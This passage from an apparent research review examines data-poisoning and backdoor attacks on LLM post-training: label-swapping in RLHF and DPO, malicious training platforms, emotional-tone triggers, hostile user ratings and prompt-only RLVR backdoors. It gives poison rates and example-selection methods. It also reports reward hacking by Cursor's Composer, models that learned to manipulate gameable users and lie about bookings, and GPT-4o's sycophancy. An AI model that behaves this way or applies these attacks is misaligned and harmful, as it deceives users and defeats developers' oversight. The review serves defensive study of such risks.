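- The 13B chat model gave way at the same rate as the 7B one. Wang and colleagues also stopped at 13 billion parameters because they could not afford more, so these results say little about much larger models.

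RL also seems to help the attacker by making the backdoor work on unfamiliar prompts. When Rando and Tramèr trained 7B models on the same poisoned data by SFT alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the trigger word did not unlock harmful answers to such prompts. They conclude that RL makes the backdoor universal, which is plausible because a reward model that has learned to reverse its preferences can apply the reversal to the policy's answers on any subject.

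Newer evidence limits that conclusion. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* replaced refusals in an SFT dataset with harmful answers and added a trigger phrase to the prompts. With 2% of the 4,500 refusals poisoned (90 examples), the model gave harmful answers to more than 90% of triggered test questions before any RL. SFT can evidently spread a backdoor to new questions if the planted answers are harmful enough. Rando and Tramèr's planted answers were only the worse of the two replies in an existing pair.

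The poor quality of Rando and Tramèr's chat models is another reason for caution. They describe their RLHF pipeline as brittle, and their sample outputs support this. The unpoisoned models answered some harmful questions with "Sorry, what?", and the models trained with 10% poisoned data answered several untriggered ones with an ellipsis. Because an empty reply counts as harmless, the finding that the models stayed safe without the trigger does not show that they stayed useful.

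The attack also requires the developer to reuse the raters' prompts and leave the labels unchecked. The developer must also let the person who writes a prompt rank its answers, as Anthropic did when it collected the dataset. Even then, poisoning 5% of the labels is hard for one person. OpenAI's InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, so an average contractor would have supplied 2.5% of the labels. A lone saboteur would need to do twice the average amount of work, poison all of it, and end every prompt with the same odd word. The murder-only attack at 3% is closer to what one person could manage.

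### The policy must already be able to misbehave

Rando and Tramèr put the poisoned examples into the SFT data as well, so their policy had already seen the secret word alongside harmful answers when RL began. They say in a footnote that they did this for simplicity and that the attack also works with clean SFT data.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* gives reason to doubt that this holds generally. Its experiments used the same Anthropic data and the same method of swapping labels on triggered prompts, but separated poison in the SFT data from poison in the preference labels. With clean SFT data, a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters showed no meaningful backdoor after PPO, even with 5% of the preference labels swapped. The attack succeeded when the SFT data was also poisoned, and poisoning 0.5% of the refusals, about 23 examples, was enough.

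The likely reason is that an SFT model trained on thousands of refusals almost never samples a harmful answer to a triggered prompt, so the corrupted reward model has almost nothing to reward. A few poisoned SFT examples supply the missing behaviour. Rando and Tramèr's SFT data contained ordinary conversations instead of a large block of refusals, which may be why their attack didn't need poisoned SFT examples.

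Baumgärtner and colleagues found a similar pattern two years earlier with a different attack. Their attacker writes the answers as well as the labels, adding finished preference pairs to a public dataset. The attack aims to make the model praise or criticise a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, without any trigger. They added 3,500 pairs to a large dataset of Reddit discussions (1%) and 2,000 to Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%). They also added the planted answers to the SFT data, making up 5.1% and 2.3% of the examples. The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters.

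The attack worked for 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. Success meant that the share of answers with the intended opinion rose over three rounds of training and reached at least 10%. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the model mentioned the target favourably in at least 95% of its top-ranked answers, whether or not the question was related to it. An attacker might regard that as a failure, since any user would notice.

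Baumgärtner and colleagues also found a rough threshold for how common the behaviour must be before the attack. The attack succeeded whenever the SFT model already produced the intended opinion in more than 5.3% of its samples. They sampled 32 answers per prompt, and at a rate of 5.3% at least one of those answers shows the behaviour about 82% of the time. The threshold probably depends on the number of samples, so an algorithm that samples fewer answers would need a more common behaviour. They used this best-of-32 procedure instead of PPO, which limits the comparison with Rando and Tramèr.

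### Attackers with more access than a rater

Wang and colleagues' method, RankPoison, omits the most conspicuous part of the attack, the altered prompts, and only swaps labels. The attacker wants the model to give longer answers, which cost more where providers charge by the token, and so picks pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer. To avoid harming safety, the attacker drops pairs that a clean reward model ranks with a wide margin, then swaps the labels on the remaining pairs with the greatest difference in length.

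They swapped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset of 330,000 comparisons and ran PPO on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters:

| | Average answer length (tokens) | Longer than the clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| Random choice among suitable pairs | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

The careful selection produced a stronger effect with less damage to safety. A second version aimed to lengthen only the answers to questions that opened with a common word. Such a word is harder to spot than a strange one, but it is a less precise trigger. The poisoned model gave longer answers to 70% of the questions with that opening, but also to 54% of the others. Its rate of harmful answers to those other questions rose from 8.5% to 14.3%.

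RankPoison requires an attacker who can search the whole dataset and choose which labels to change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call their study a worst case. A single rater sees only the pairs they are given, so the attack fits a dishonest data supplier, or an employee who manages the data, better than the annotator the paper describes.

Whoever provides the training software also has that view. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers a platform that someone has built or modified to sabotage certain customers. The platform runs a classifier over the customer's preference data. If the classifier finds examples on the attacker's chosen topic, the platform swaps their labels before training the reward model. It leaves other customers' jobs alone. Open-source RLHF libraries have millions of downloads, so a hidden change in one could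 reach many developers.

In one test, a customer wants a model that produces less hate speech. A quarter of the 6,192 comparisons contained hate speech. Swapping the labels on all of these lowered the accuracy of a DistilBERT reward model from 65.7% to 59.1%, and that of a small GPT-2 reward model from 66.7% to 63.4%. A clean reward model then gave different scores to answers from the policies, which were GPT-2 models with at most 762 million parameters.

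The experiment is weak evidence about the threat. The strongest version poisons 25% of the whole dataset, five times Rando and Tramèr's threshold, and the results show shifted score distributions but not how often the models produced hate speech. The shift did not follow the same pattern in the largest model. The scenario probably also understates the danger, because a platform that controls the code is not limited to what a rater can do and could change the rewards directly or insert its own completions.

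### Anger as a trigger

The attack in *GREAT* uses an angry tone as its trigger instead of a secret word, so that it can work on users who don't know the trigger exists. It targets users who make violent requests while angry. Dutta, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate about 4,700 angry phrases, grouped similar ones, and added a representative selection to violent prompts with swapped labels. They then tested the models, trained mainly with DPO, on violent prompts that ended in angry phrases absent from the training data.

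Poisoning with varied angry phrases works much better than poisoning with a fixed word when prompts contain unfamiliar angry phrases. With 1% of the data poisoned with varied phrases, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 72% of violent prompts containing unfamiliar angry phrases, compared with 48% for a model poisoned with a fixed rare word. The fixed-word model reached 71% when the prompt contained its own word. With 10% of the data poisoned, the figures for unfamiliar phrases were 86% and 51%. Fear also worked as a trigger.

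Larger models were no more resistant to the attack. With the fixed word and 1% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate on the model's own trigger rose from 55.5% at one billion parameters to 66% at three billion and 71% at eight billion. These models are different releases in the Llama 3 family, so size may not be the only cause.

*GREAT* also includes PPO runs, and on their face these overturn Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold. With 1% poison and a fixed word, a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 62% of triggered violent prompts after PPO. Three things reduce the conflict:

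- The attack covered violent requests alone. About 8,600 prompts in the dataset fell into that group, so 1% of the whole dataset, about 425 examples, was roughly 5% of the violent prompts.
- The SFT data contained poison, which the experiments on sequential poisoning suggest is a large advantage.
- The models were not very safe to begin with. The same PPO model gave harmful answers to 44% of violent prompts with unfamiliar angry phrases, which it had no reason to treat as a trigger.

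With that last figure as a rough control, the effect of the fixed word is about 19 percentage points. The paper's own measure of unintended harm, about 24% for this model, is a poor baseline because only a quarter of its test prompts were violent. The result still weakens any claim that an attack on PPO needs thousands of examples, at least when the attack targets only one subject.

### Does DPO tolerate less poison than PPO?

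Since false labels act directly on the policy in DPO, an attacker might need fewer of them than in PPO. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reported in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, while PPO requires at least 4%. They used Rando and Tramèr's data and type of attack on Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 billion parameters.

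The two percentages are not directly comparable. Pathmanathan and colleagues took the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr, who chose the poisoned examples at random. The DPO figure is for an attacker with inside knowledge, who trains a clean copy of the victim model with DPO, ranks every pair by how strongly that copy separates the two answers, and poisons the top-ranked pairs. The table gives GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts were after five passes over the data.

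| Share poisoned | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Randomly chosen poisoned examples had no visible effect up to 1% and began to work at around 4–5%, close to the rate that worked on Rando and Tramèr's PPO models. The advantage at 0.5% came from selecting the examples, and it took time to appear. After two passes, the selected examples scored only 2.09, against 1.99 for random ones. The 0.5% attack was also much less effective on Mistral than the 1% attack.

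A dishonest rater could not select examples this way, because doing so requires access to the full dataset and a copy of the victim model. The best examples also differ between models. Mistral's and Gemma's lists shared 22% of the top 0.5%, but Llama 2's had almost no overlap with either. The attack also relied on the trigger. When Pathmanathan and colleagues swapped labels without adding one, they had to poison about 25% of the data, even with selected examples.

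Why should selection help so much with DPO? Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, supply part of the theory. They analyse a simplified, log-linear policy, in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features $\psi$. Swapping one label changes the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, by

$$\Delta g = o\,\beta\,\big[\psi(x,a)-\psi(x,a')\big]$$

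where $a$ and $a'$ are the two answers, $o$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the original label, and $\beta$ is DPO's penalty strength. The model's current state does not appear in the formula. The same holds for a reward model: the opposing pushes of 0.12 and 0.88 in the earlier example differ by exactly 1, and they would do so at any other score gap.

Each swapped label therefore gives the model a fixed push whose size and direction depend only on how the two answers differ. The attacker must find a small set of pushes that add up to the desired change, and some pairs contribute far more than others. Yang and colleagues prove that an exact attack needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ swaps, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target model. The further the target is from what the honest data support, the more labels the attacker must change. In real neural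 networks the push also varies with the model's state, so the theory explains why it helps to choose pairs carefully but does not predict a poisoning rate.

Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO resists poison because it learns in two stages, but they ran no PPO experiments to test this. Other results suggest that the protection comes only from the second stage. Yang and colleagues show that the fixed push also applies to a reward model with linear scores, and Rando and Tramèr corrupted reward models by poisoning 0.5% of the data. The first stage of RLHF, which trains the reward model, is therefore about as easy to poison as DPO. In the second stage, the policy has to produce the bad behaviour before the reward model can reinforce it.

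The fairest comparison is in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, which tested both methods on the same model and data with randomly chosen poison. With clean SFT data, DPO reached a 100% attack success rate at 2% poison, while PPO showed no meaningful effect at 5%. DPO is thus more fragile even when the attacker has no inside knowledge, though this was a single small model. When the SFT data was also poisoned, the attack succeeded against both methods. *GREAT* also used poisoned SFT data and found only a small gap, with the fixed word succeeding on 66% of prompts after DPO and 62% after PPO at a 1% poison rate. The sampling explanation predicts both results, because PPO can reward misbehaviour that the policy already sometimes produces.

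Poisoning the SFT data also takes few examples. In the DPO experiments, poisoning 0.5% of the SFT refusals and 1% of the preference pairs worked better than poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone. The refusal dataset is much smaller, so if the run used all 42,500 Anthropic comparisons, the combined attack needed about 450 examples and the preference-only attack about 640. An attacker who can reach both datasets can therefore mount a more effective attack with fewer examples, and a developer who tests poisoning of each dataset separately will underestimate the risk.

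The planted behaviour can be as mild as a negative attitude to AI. In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset had a preferred answer that expressed this attitude and a rejected answer that gave similar information without it. After one pass of training, both models tested gave such answers to new prompts more often, and their scores on an ordinary benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness still improved. A filter that looks for harmful text would find little in such pairs.

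## Can ordinary users change a model with their ratings alone?

An ordinary user has less access than any attacker in the previous experiments. They can type prompts and rate answers with a thumbs up or down, but they can't write the answers or see the rest of the training data. In the most direct test of such an attacker, 200 hostile ratings made a small model favour false statements in multiple-choice questions. The effect mostly disappeared when the model had to answer in its own words, except when the target was insecure code. The experiment used preference tuning on simulated logs, so it didn't test RL or a deployed chatbot.

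Users have influenced chatbots before by means other than ratings. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which people sent a chatbot toxic messages, and the chatbot picked up the behaviour when its developers updated it on its own conversations. Ratings give a user less control because the model writes every answer being rated.

Hillel and colleagues (2025) list three reasons developers have seen ratings as low-risk. One person's ratings are a tiny share of the total, many researchers think preference tuning changes a model's tone and not its knowledge, and users can't dictate what the model writes. Their attack, LLM Hypnosis, challenges all three assumptions.

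### Rewarding one of the model's own variations

An attacker who can only prompt the model and rate its answers can write a prompt that makes the model give a false statement on some tries and an ordinary answer on others. The attacker rates the false statement up and the ordinary answer down, and the provider later trains on those ratings.

The prompt has to resemble the question the attacker expects other people to ask. The model should also give the attacker's preferred answer to it about half the time, because the average effect of ratings, as in RL, is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability of that answer.

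The attacker could easily get close to an even split. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time, and two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47% and 68% of the time. At these rates p(1−p) is between 0.22 and 0.25, close to its peak. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check that a strong model would follow such prompts, and didn't train it. Their false statements were harmless enough for the models to repeat on request. A model would probably refuse requests for dangerous content more often, leaving the attacker fewer such answers to reward.

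### What 200 hostile ratings changed

The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 examples. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and the other 1,800 came from a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users. The attacker wanted the model to describe invented animals as real, to repeat false financial news, or to write code with a security flaw.

Hillel and colleagues first measured how much preference tuning could change a model if the attacker had direct access to the data and could pair the target question with any answer. After this tuning, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Preference tuning can therefore teach false facts as well as a style, and a general test would not reveal them.

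They then limited the attacker to prompts and ratings:

| Attacker's goal | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Choice of two statements | 5% | 51%, or 65% when the attacker's prompts included the target question |
| False financial news | Choice of two statements | 34% | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | Choice of two programs | – | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open coding task | – | 60% |
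| Invented animals, false news | Open question | – | No clear effect |

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the 51% result for invented animals means the model went from rejecting the false statement to having almost no preference. The 53% result for insecure code is also close to chance. The false-news result is stronger, though the model already chose the false headline about a third of the time before the attack.

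The open-ended questions matter more than the two-choice ones, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. The model kept its original answers to open-ended questions about invented animals and false news even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 training examples. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16% of answers. An attacker with direct access needed only 200 examples to reach 93%.

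This gap likely exists because the attacker's prompts already contain the false statement. The model can therefore learn to prefer the statement when a prompt offers it without learning to produce it unprompted.

Insecure code was the exception. The flaw switched off the check that a website's security certificate is genuine, letting attackers intercept the connection. After training on 200 hostile examples, the model included the flaw in 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues give no starting rate, so the size of the change is unclear. They suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already write than to override what it knows. If they are right, ratings are most dangerous where a model already gives both good and bad answers and few users can tell them apart.

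### Do honest ratings drown out the attack?

On false news, 100 hostile examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. When Hillel and colleagues mixed in 10,000 ordinary examples, 100 for each hostile one, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They suggest that ordinary feedback cancels little of the effect because it mostly pushes the model in unrelated directions, while the hostile examples all push it in the same direction.

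If that is right, honest ratings should protect a model when they concern the same question, but the experiment did not test this. Nobody but the attacker rates answers about an invented animal, whereas many people ask chatbots about the stock market and would mark down a report of a crash that never happened. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, other ratings could also outnumber the attacker's by far more than 100 to one. Still, the experiment shows that a large volume of unrelated feedback gives little protection.

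The evidence that the attack works with other training methods is weaker. With DPO, the figures for invented animals were 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers. KTO reached 51% to 65% on the same multiple-choice task, although Hillel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable.

### What simulated logs leave out

A script, rather than real users, assembled the training set from prepared answers and assigned every rating. This is a reasonable way to test how hostile ratings affect training once they are in the dataset, but it can't show whether a provider would let them in. A provider could remove odd prompts, limit how many ratings it accepts from one account or have people review a sample. A few hundred conversations with the same unusual structure would be easy to spot if anyone looked. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate the safeguards in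 commercial systems.

The results also don't carry over directly to RLHF, where the policy would have to produce the false statement again during RL. If the developer reused the attacker's prompts at that stage, the policy would produce the statement about half the time, and the reward model could reinforce it. If the developer used only ordinary questions, the policy would almost never produce it, and the attack would probably fail.

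### How providers use ratings

The attack matters only if providers train on ratings from the public, and the largest ones say they may. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation when someone rates an answer, even if that person has opted out of training. The training data could therefore include the attacker's prompt as well as the rating. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train models on it.

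When a user submits feedback, Google collects it along with up to 24 hours of their recent chats, even if they have turned off the setting that saves their activity. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, specially trained teams review this material, which might catch a crude attack. Google and Anthropic also separate feedback from the user's account. This protects privacy but could make it harder to notice that one person sent 200 similar ratings, unless the company checks before separating them.

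These policies describe what companies may do, and they don't explain how a rating enters training. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has been more specific. Its Tab model suggests code as the user types, and the company uses RL to train it on whether users accept the suggestions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

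$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Under this rule, one malicious acceptance cancels three honest rejections. The real reward is more complicated. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so a single attacker would have little effect on suggestions for common code. Suggestions for rare code with few other users would be more exposed.

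Cursor later extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the company could release a new version every five hours, after automated tests for regressions. They also reported that the model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward. At first the company discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written.

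Cursor found and fixed both problems, but its posts on Tab and Composer don't discuss malicious users. Jain calls the approach unusual and says most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, user ratings contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

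OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several reward signals the company combines during RL. The company believes that this signal, together with changes to memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

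OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described user ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood OpenAI's later account to mean that it had used a reward based on user ratings for the first time. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

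There was no attacker in this case. Many honest users prefer agreeable answers, and together they can shift a model in a way that one person can't. The episode is more useful as evidence of how likely a provider is to notice a smaller, deliberate change. OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, and none of its launch tests measured flattery.

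Those checks missed a change that was clear within days of release, so they would be unlikely to catch a false claim about one company or a flaw in one type of code. OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch and that it is adding tests for flattery. Those tests would help prevent a repeat, but catching a targeted attack would require tests on the subject the attacker chose.

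### When users reward harmful answers

Researchers have also studied users who reward harmful answers without intending an attack. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ratings from simulated users. Harmful answers could win the approval of some of these users. For example, a user who wanted an excuse to drink would approve of an answer that encouraged drinking.

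In a therapy setting where only 2% of users were gameable, meaning they could be manipulated into giving positive feedback, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The result resembles a backdoor whose trigger is a type of user. Williams and colleagues point out that malicious users could give the same kind of feedback deliberately.

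The safeguards tested worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in a travel-booking task, filtering stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings and it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

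Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO instead of KTO. Another language model played the users, half of whom were gameable, and rated five completions per prompt. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were. The main measure was the difference in harm between answers to gameable users and answers to the others.

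The table shows how this difference changed with model size. A correlation of +1 would mean that larger models always learned more targeted harm, and −1 would mean that they always learned less.

| Setting | Harm that could earn a high rating | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encouraging an existing harmful habit | −0.84 |
| General advice | Encouraging someone to try something harmful | +0.81 |
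| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's politics | +0.72 |

The therapy and advice tasks are similar, so Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the cause of the reversal. The therapy chatbot's instructions gave it a therapist's role and described some users as easily persuaded. The advice chatbot had to infer this from a user's validation-seeking tone. Giving the advice chatbot a therapist's role was enough to remove the link between model size and greater harm. The results came close to the therapy results only after the researchers also added descriptions of the users and removed the differences in tone. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at picking up hints about what a user wants to hear.

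In the therapy setting, safety training rather than size seems to protect models from learning harmful behavior. Two 7-billion-parameter models without chat and safety training learned about as much of it as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models learned little or none. The researchers made this comparison only in the therapy setting. In the other two settings, larger safety-trained models learned more harmful behavior than smaller ones, but this doesn't show that safety training caused the increase.

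Tests before training did not reliably predict the outcome. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measurable difference between the two groups of users, but after training the 4-billion model showed a larger difference than the two smallest Qwen models. Most safety benchmarks also failed to predict the harm. A flattery benchmark predicted it reliably only in the advice setting, where models that flattered less before training learned less harmful behavior.

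The evidence has limits. The correlation for political questions fell as low as 0.12 when the researchers left out a single model. The ratings came from one language model, and when a second one rated a sample of the same answers, its ratings were within one point of the first's on a ten-point scale only 12% of the time.

### Why KTO might spread harm more easily than GRPO

Eshuijs and colleagues argue that safety training offers more protection under GRPO than under the KTO procedure that Williams and colleagues used. Both methods sample answers from the current model, but they select training examples differently. The KTO procedure collected 160 conversations on different prompts and trained only on the 10 with the highest ratings and the 10 with the lowest. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, a batch of 160 contains at least one harmful answer about 80% of the time. If a gameable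 user rates that answer highly, it can become one of the 10 positive examples, making its share of those examples 16 times its share of the batch.

GRPO compares five answers to the same prompt, and only 4.9% of these groups contain a harmful answer. No later step selects the highest-rated answers across all prompts, so GRPO has fewer harmful answers to reinforce when the model is safety-trained.

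This argument is plausible, but Eshuijs and colleagues tested only GRPO, so they have no direct comparison with other methods. GRPO also gives a rare answer a large advantage when it appears. The protection lasts only while harmful answers stay rare, which may explain why the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model became no more harmful in the first half of training and then sharply more harmful.

A hostile user can weaken this protection by choosing the prompt. In Hillel and colleagues' attack, the wanted answer appears about half the time, and at that rate 94% of groups of five would contain both versions. If a provider used such prompts in GRPO and rewarded the answers according to the user's ratings, the algorithm could reinforce the wanted answer in most groups. The KTO results on open questions suggest that the effect would spread much more easily to ordinary requests for insecure code than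 to questions about invented facts.

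## Are rewards from a program or an AI judge harder to corrupt?

RLVR has no preference labels to corrupt, but the people who supply the training questions can still manipulate the model. Guo and colleagues added 200 prompts to ordinary training sets, left the checking program untouched, and produced models that answered harmful requests when a trigger appeared. AI judges, which developers use where no program can check an answer, make more exploitable mistakes than programs do. A model in training often finds those mistakes even when no attacker is involved.

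### What an honest checker rules out

The nearest equivalent of a false label in RLVR is a false reference answer, and planting those achieves little. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a formula that helps explain why. Suppose the checker passes a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and fails a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, at random. If $r^*$ is the reward a completion deserves, the average reward it receives is

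$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

The first term is the same for every completion, so GRPO's group baseline subtracts it. The honest signal remains, shrunk by the factor $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, and training still moves in the right direction as long as that factor is positive. Reversing 40% of the rewards leaves a factor of 0.2. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% after honest training. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed at 30%, so some models tolerate much less error than the formula implies.

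False reference answers do more damage when they match mistakes the model often makes, because the model is then rewarded for those mistakes. Even so, replacing 10% of the reference answers in this way lowered scores across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered scores by 9.8 points. The attack makes the model worse at mathematics but doesn't let the attacker control anything else it does.

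The score is vulnerable because it doesn't depend on the text before the final answer, and GRPO applies it to every token. A completion that contains instructions for a crime followed by the correct sum earns the maximum score.

### A backdoor made only of prompts

In Guo and colleagues' attack, the attacker publishes a dataset that developers download and mix with their own. Each poisoned prompt contains a genuine task, such as a mathematics problem with its correct reference answer, and a harmful request. The attacker words the prompt so that the model earns a reward of 1 if it complies with the harmful request and solves the task, and 0 if it refuses. The checker makes no mistake, since every answer it passes is correct.

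The attack works only if the model sometimes complies, so Guo and colleagues first tried candidate prompts on other open models. They kept those that had produced both a harmful answer and a correct solution, then chose the 200 with the most varied results. Removing the first filter cut attack success on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 forbidden requests, from 59.0% to 9.3%, while removing the second cut it to 42.6%. An attacker therefore needs models similar to the victim's to test prompts on, but not the victim's model itself.

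The honest training data consisted of 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming tasks, so the 200 poisoned prompts made up 1.5% to 2.4% of the mixture. The table gives the mathematics results. All the models are chat versions that already had safety training.

| Model | Attack success before training | After honest training | After poisoned training | Mathematics score, honest training | Mathematics score, poisoned training |
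|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% | 38.1% |

A developer who looked only at mathematics scores would not notice the poisoning. Safety tests without the trigger would not help much either. Llama3-8B's score on those tests fell from 27.6% to 22.6% after unpoisoned RLVR on mathematics and to 22.1% after poisoned training, so ordinary RLVR lowered the score by 5 points and the poison lowered it by only another 0.5.

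Results for science and programming were similar. Attack success also depended on the number of poisoned prompts and hardly at all on the amount of honest data, as researchers have found for pretraining. Adding more honest data is therefore unlikely to protect a developer.

Longer reasoning didn't protect the model either. When Guo and colleagues attacked a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack's success rate rose from 22.5% to 84.2%. The rate was 83% when the model reasoned briefly and 87% when it reasoned at length. The harmful text came at the end, after a long stretch of legitimate work, so a filter that reads only the beginning of an answer would miss it.

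### How far to trust the figures

In Guo and colleagues' results, attack success across the five models and three subjects averages 14% before poisoning and 69% after. This rise of 55 percentage points is smaller than the figure in their abstract, where they state that the trigger degrades safety by an average of 73%.

Even that rise probably overstates what the poison did. More detailed tests on Qwen2.5-7B include the clean model, with and without the trigger, on three sets of harmful requests:

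| Qwen2.5-7B | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 2.0% | 23.0% | 16.9% | 14.0% |
| Clean model, trigger | 18.0% | 31.0% | 21.4% | 23.5% |
| Clean model, an existing jailbreak based on persuasion | 76.0% | 62.0% | 84.2% | 74.1% |
| Poisoned model, trigger | 59.0% | 64.5% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The trigger is a long set of instructions that works as a weak jailbreak even on a clean model. The 13.9% starting rate in the mathematics results is almost exactly the clean model's average without the trigger, so the fairer starting point appears to be its 23.5% rate with the trigger. The poison then accounts for about 42 points rather than 53. When a second automatic judge scored the same answers, the trigger raised the clean model's rate by less (20% to 22%), and the rate after poisoning was lower (56%).

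The persuasion jailbreak needs no access to the training data, and on the clean model it beat the backdoor on two of the three tests. These models were easy to break even without poisoning. Poisoning makes the attack more convenient, because the attacker only has to attach the trigger to a plain request. It also makes the attack stronger when combined with the jailbreak, which succeeded 86% of the time on average.

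The success rates also count a request as answered if any of eight sampled answers is harmful. A rate of 67.1% could therefore mean that as few as 13% of individual answers were harmful, if every request were equally likely to succeed, or as many as 67%, if the same requests succeeded on every sample. Guo and colleagues report that the mean of their harm measure on this model rose from 0.05 to 0.35, which would fit a per-answer rate between those two percentages.

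The attack is also easy to notice. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger is much longer than those used in SFT attacks and easier to detect, even when disguised. Harmful requests would stand out in a set of mathematics problems, so a developer who screened the prompts would have a good chance of finding them. The paper doesn't test this, because none of its four defences screens the training data. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters, and a larger model with stronger safety training might never comply often enough for the reward to change its behaviour.

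### Is RLVR easier to poison than SFT or RLHF?

Planting a backdoor still takes fewer poisoned examples with SFT than with RLVR. On familiar kinds of request, Guo and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned SFT examples to match the effect of 200 poisoned RLVR prompts. The two attacks differed on unfamiliar harms, which they tested with requests for harmful actions by AI agents and for malicious code. That comparison used one model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 200 poisoned examples for each attack.

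| | No attack | SFT backdoor | RLVR backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
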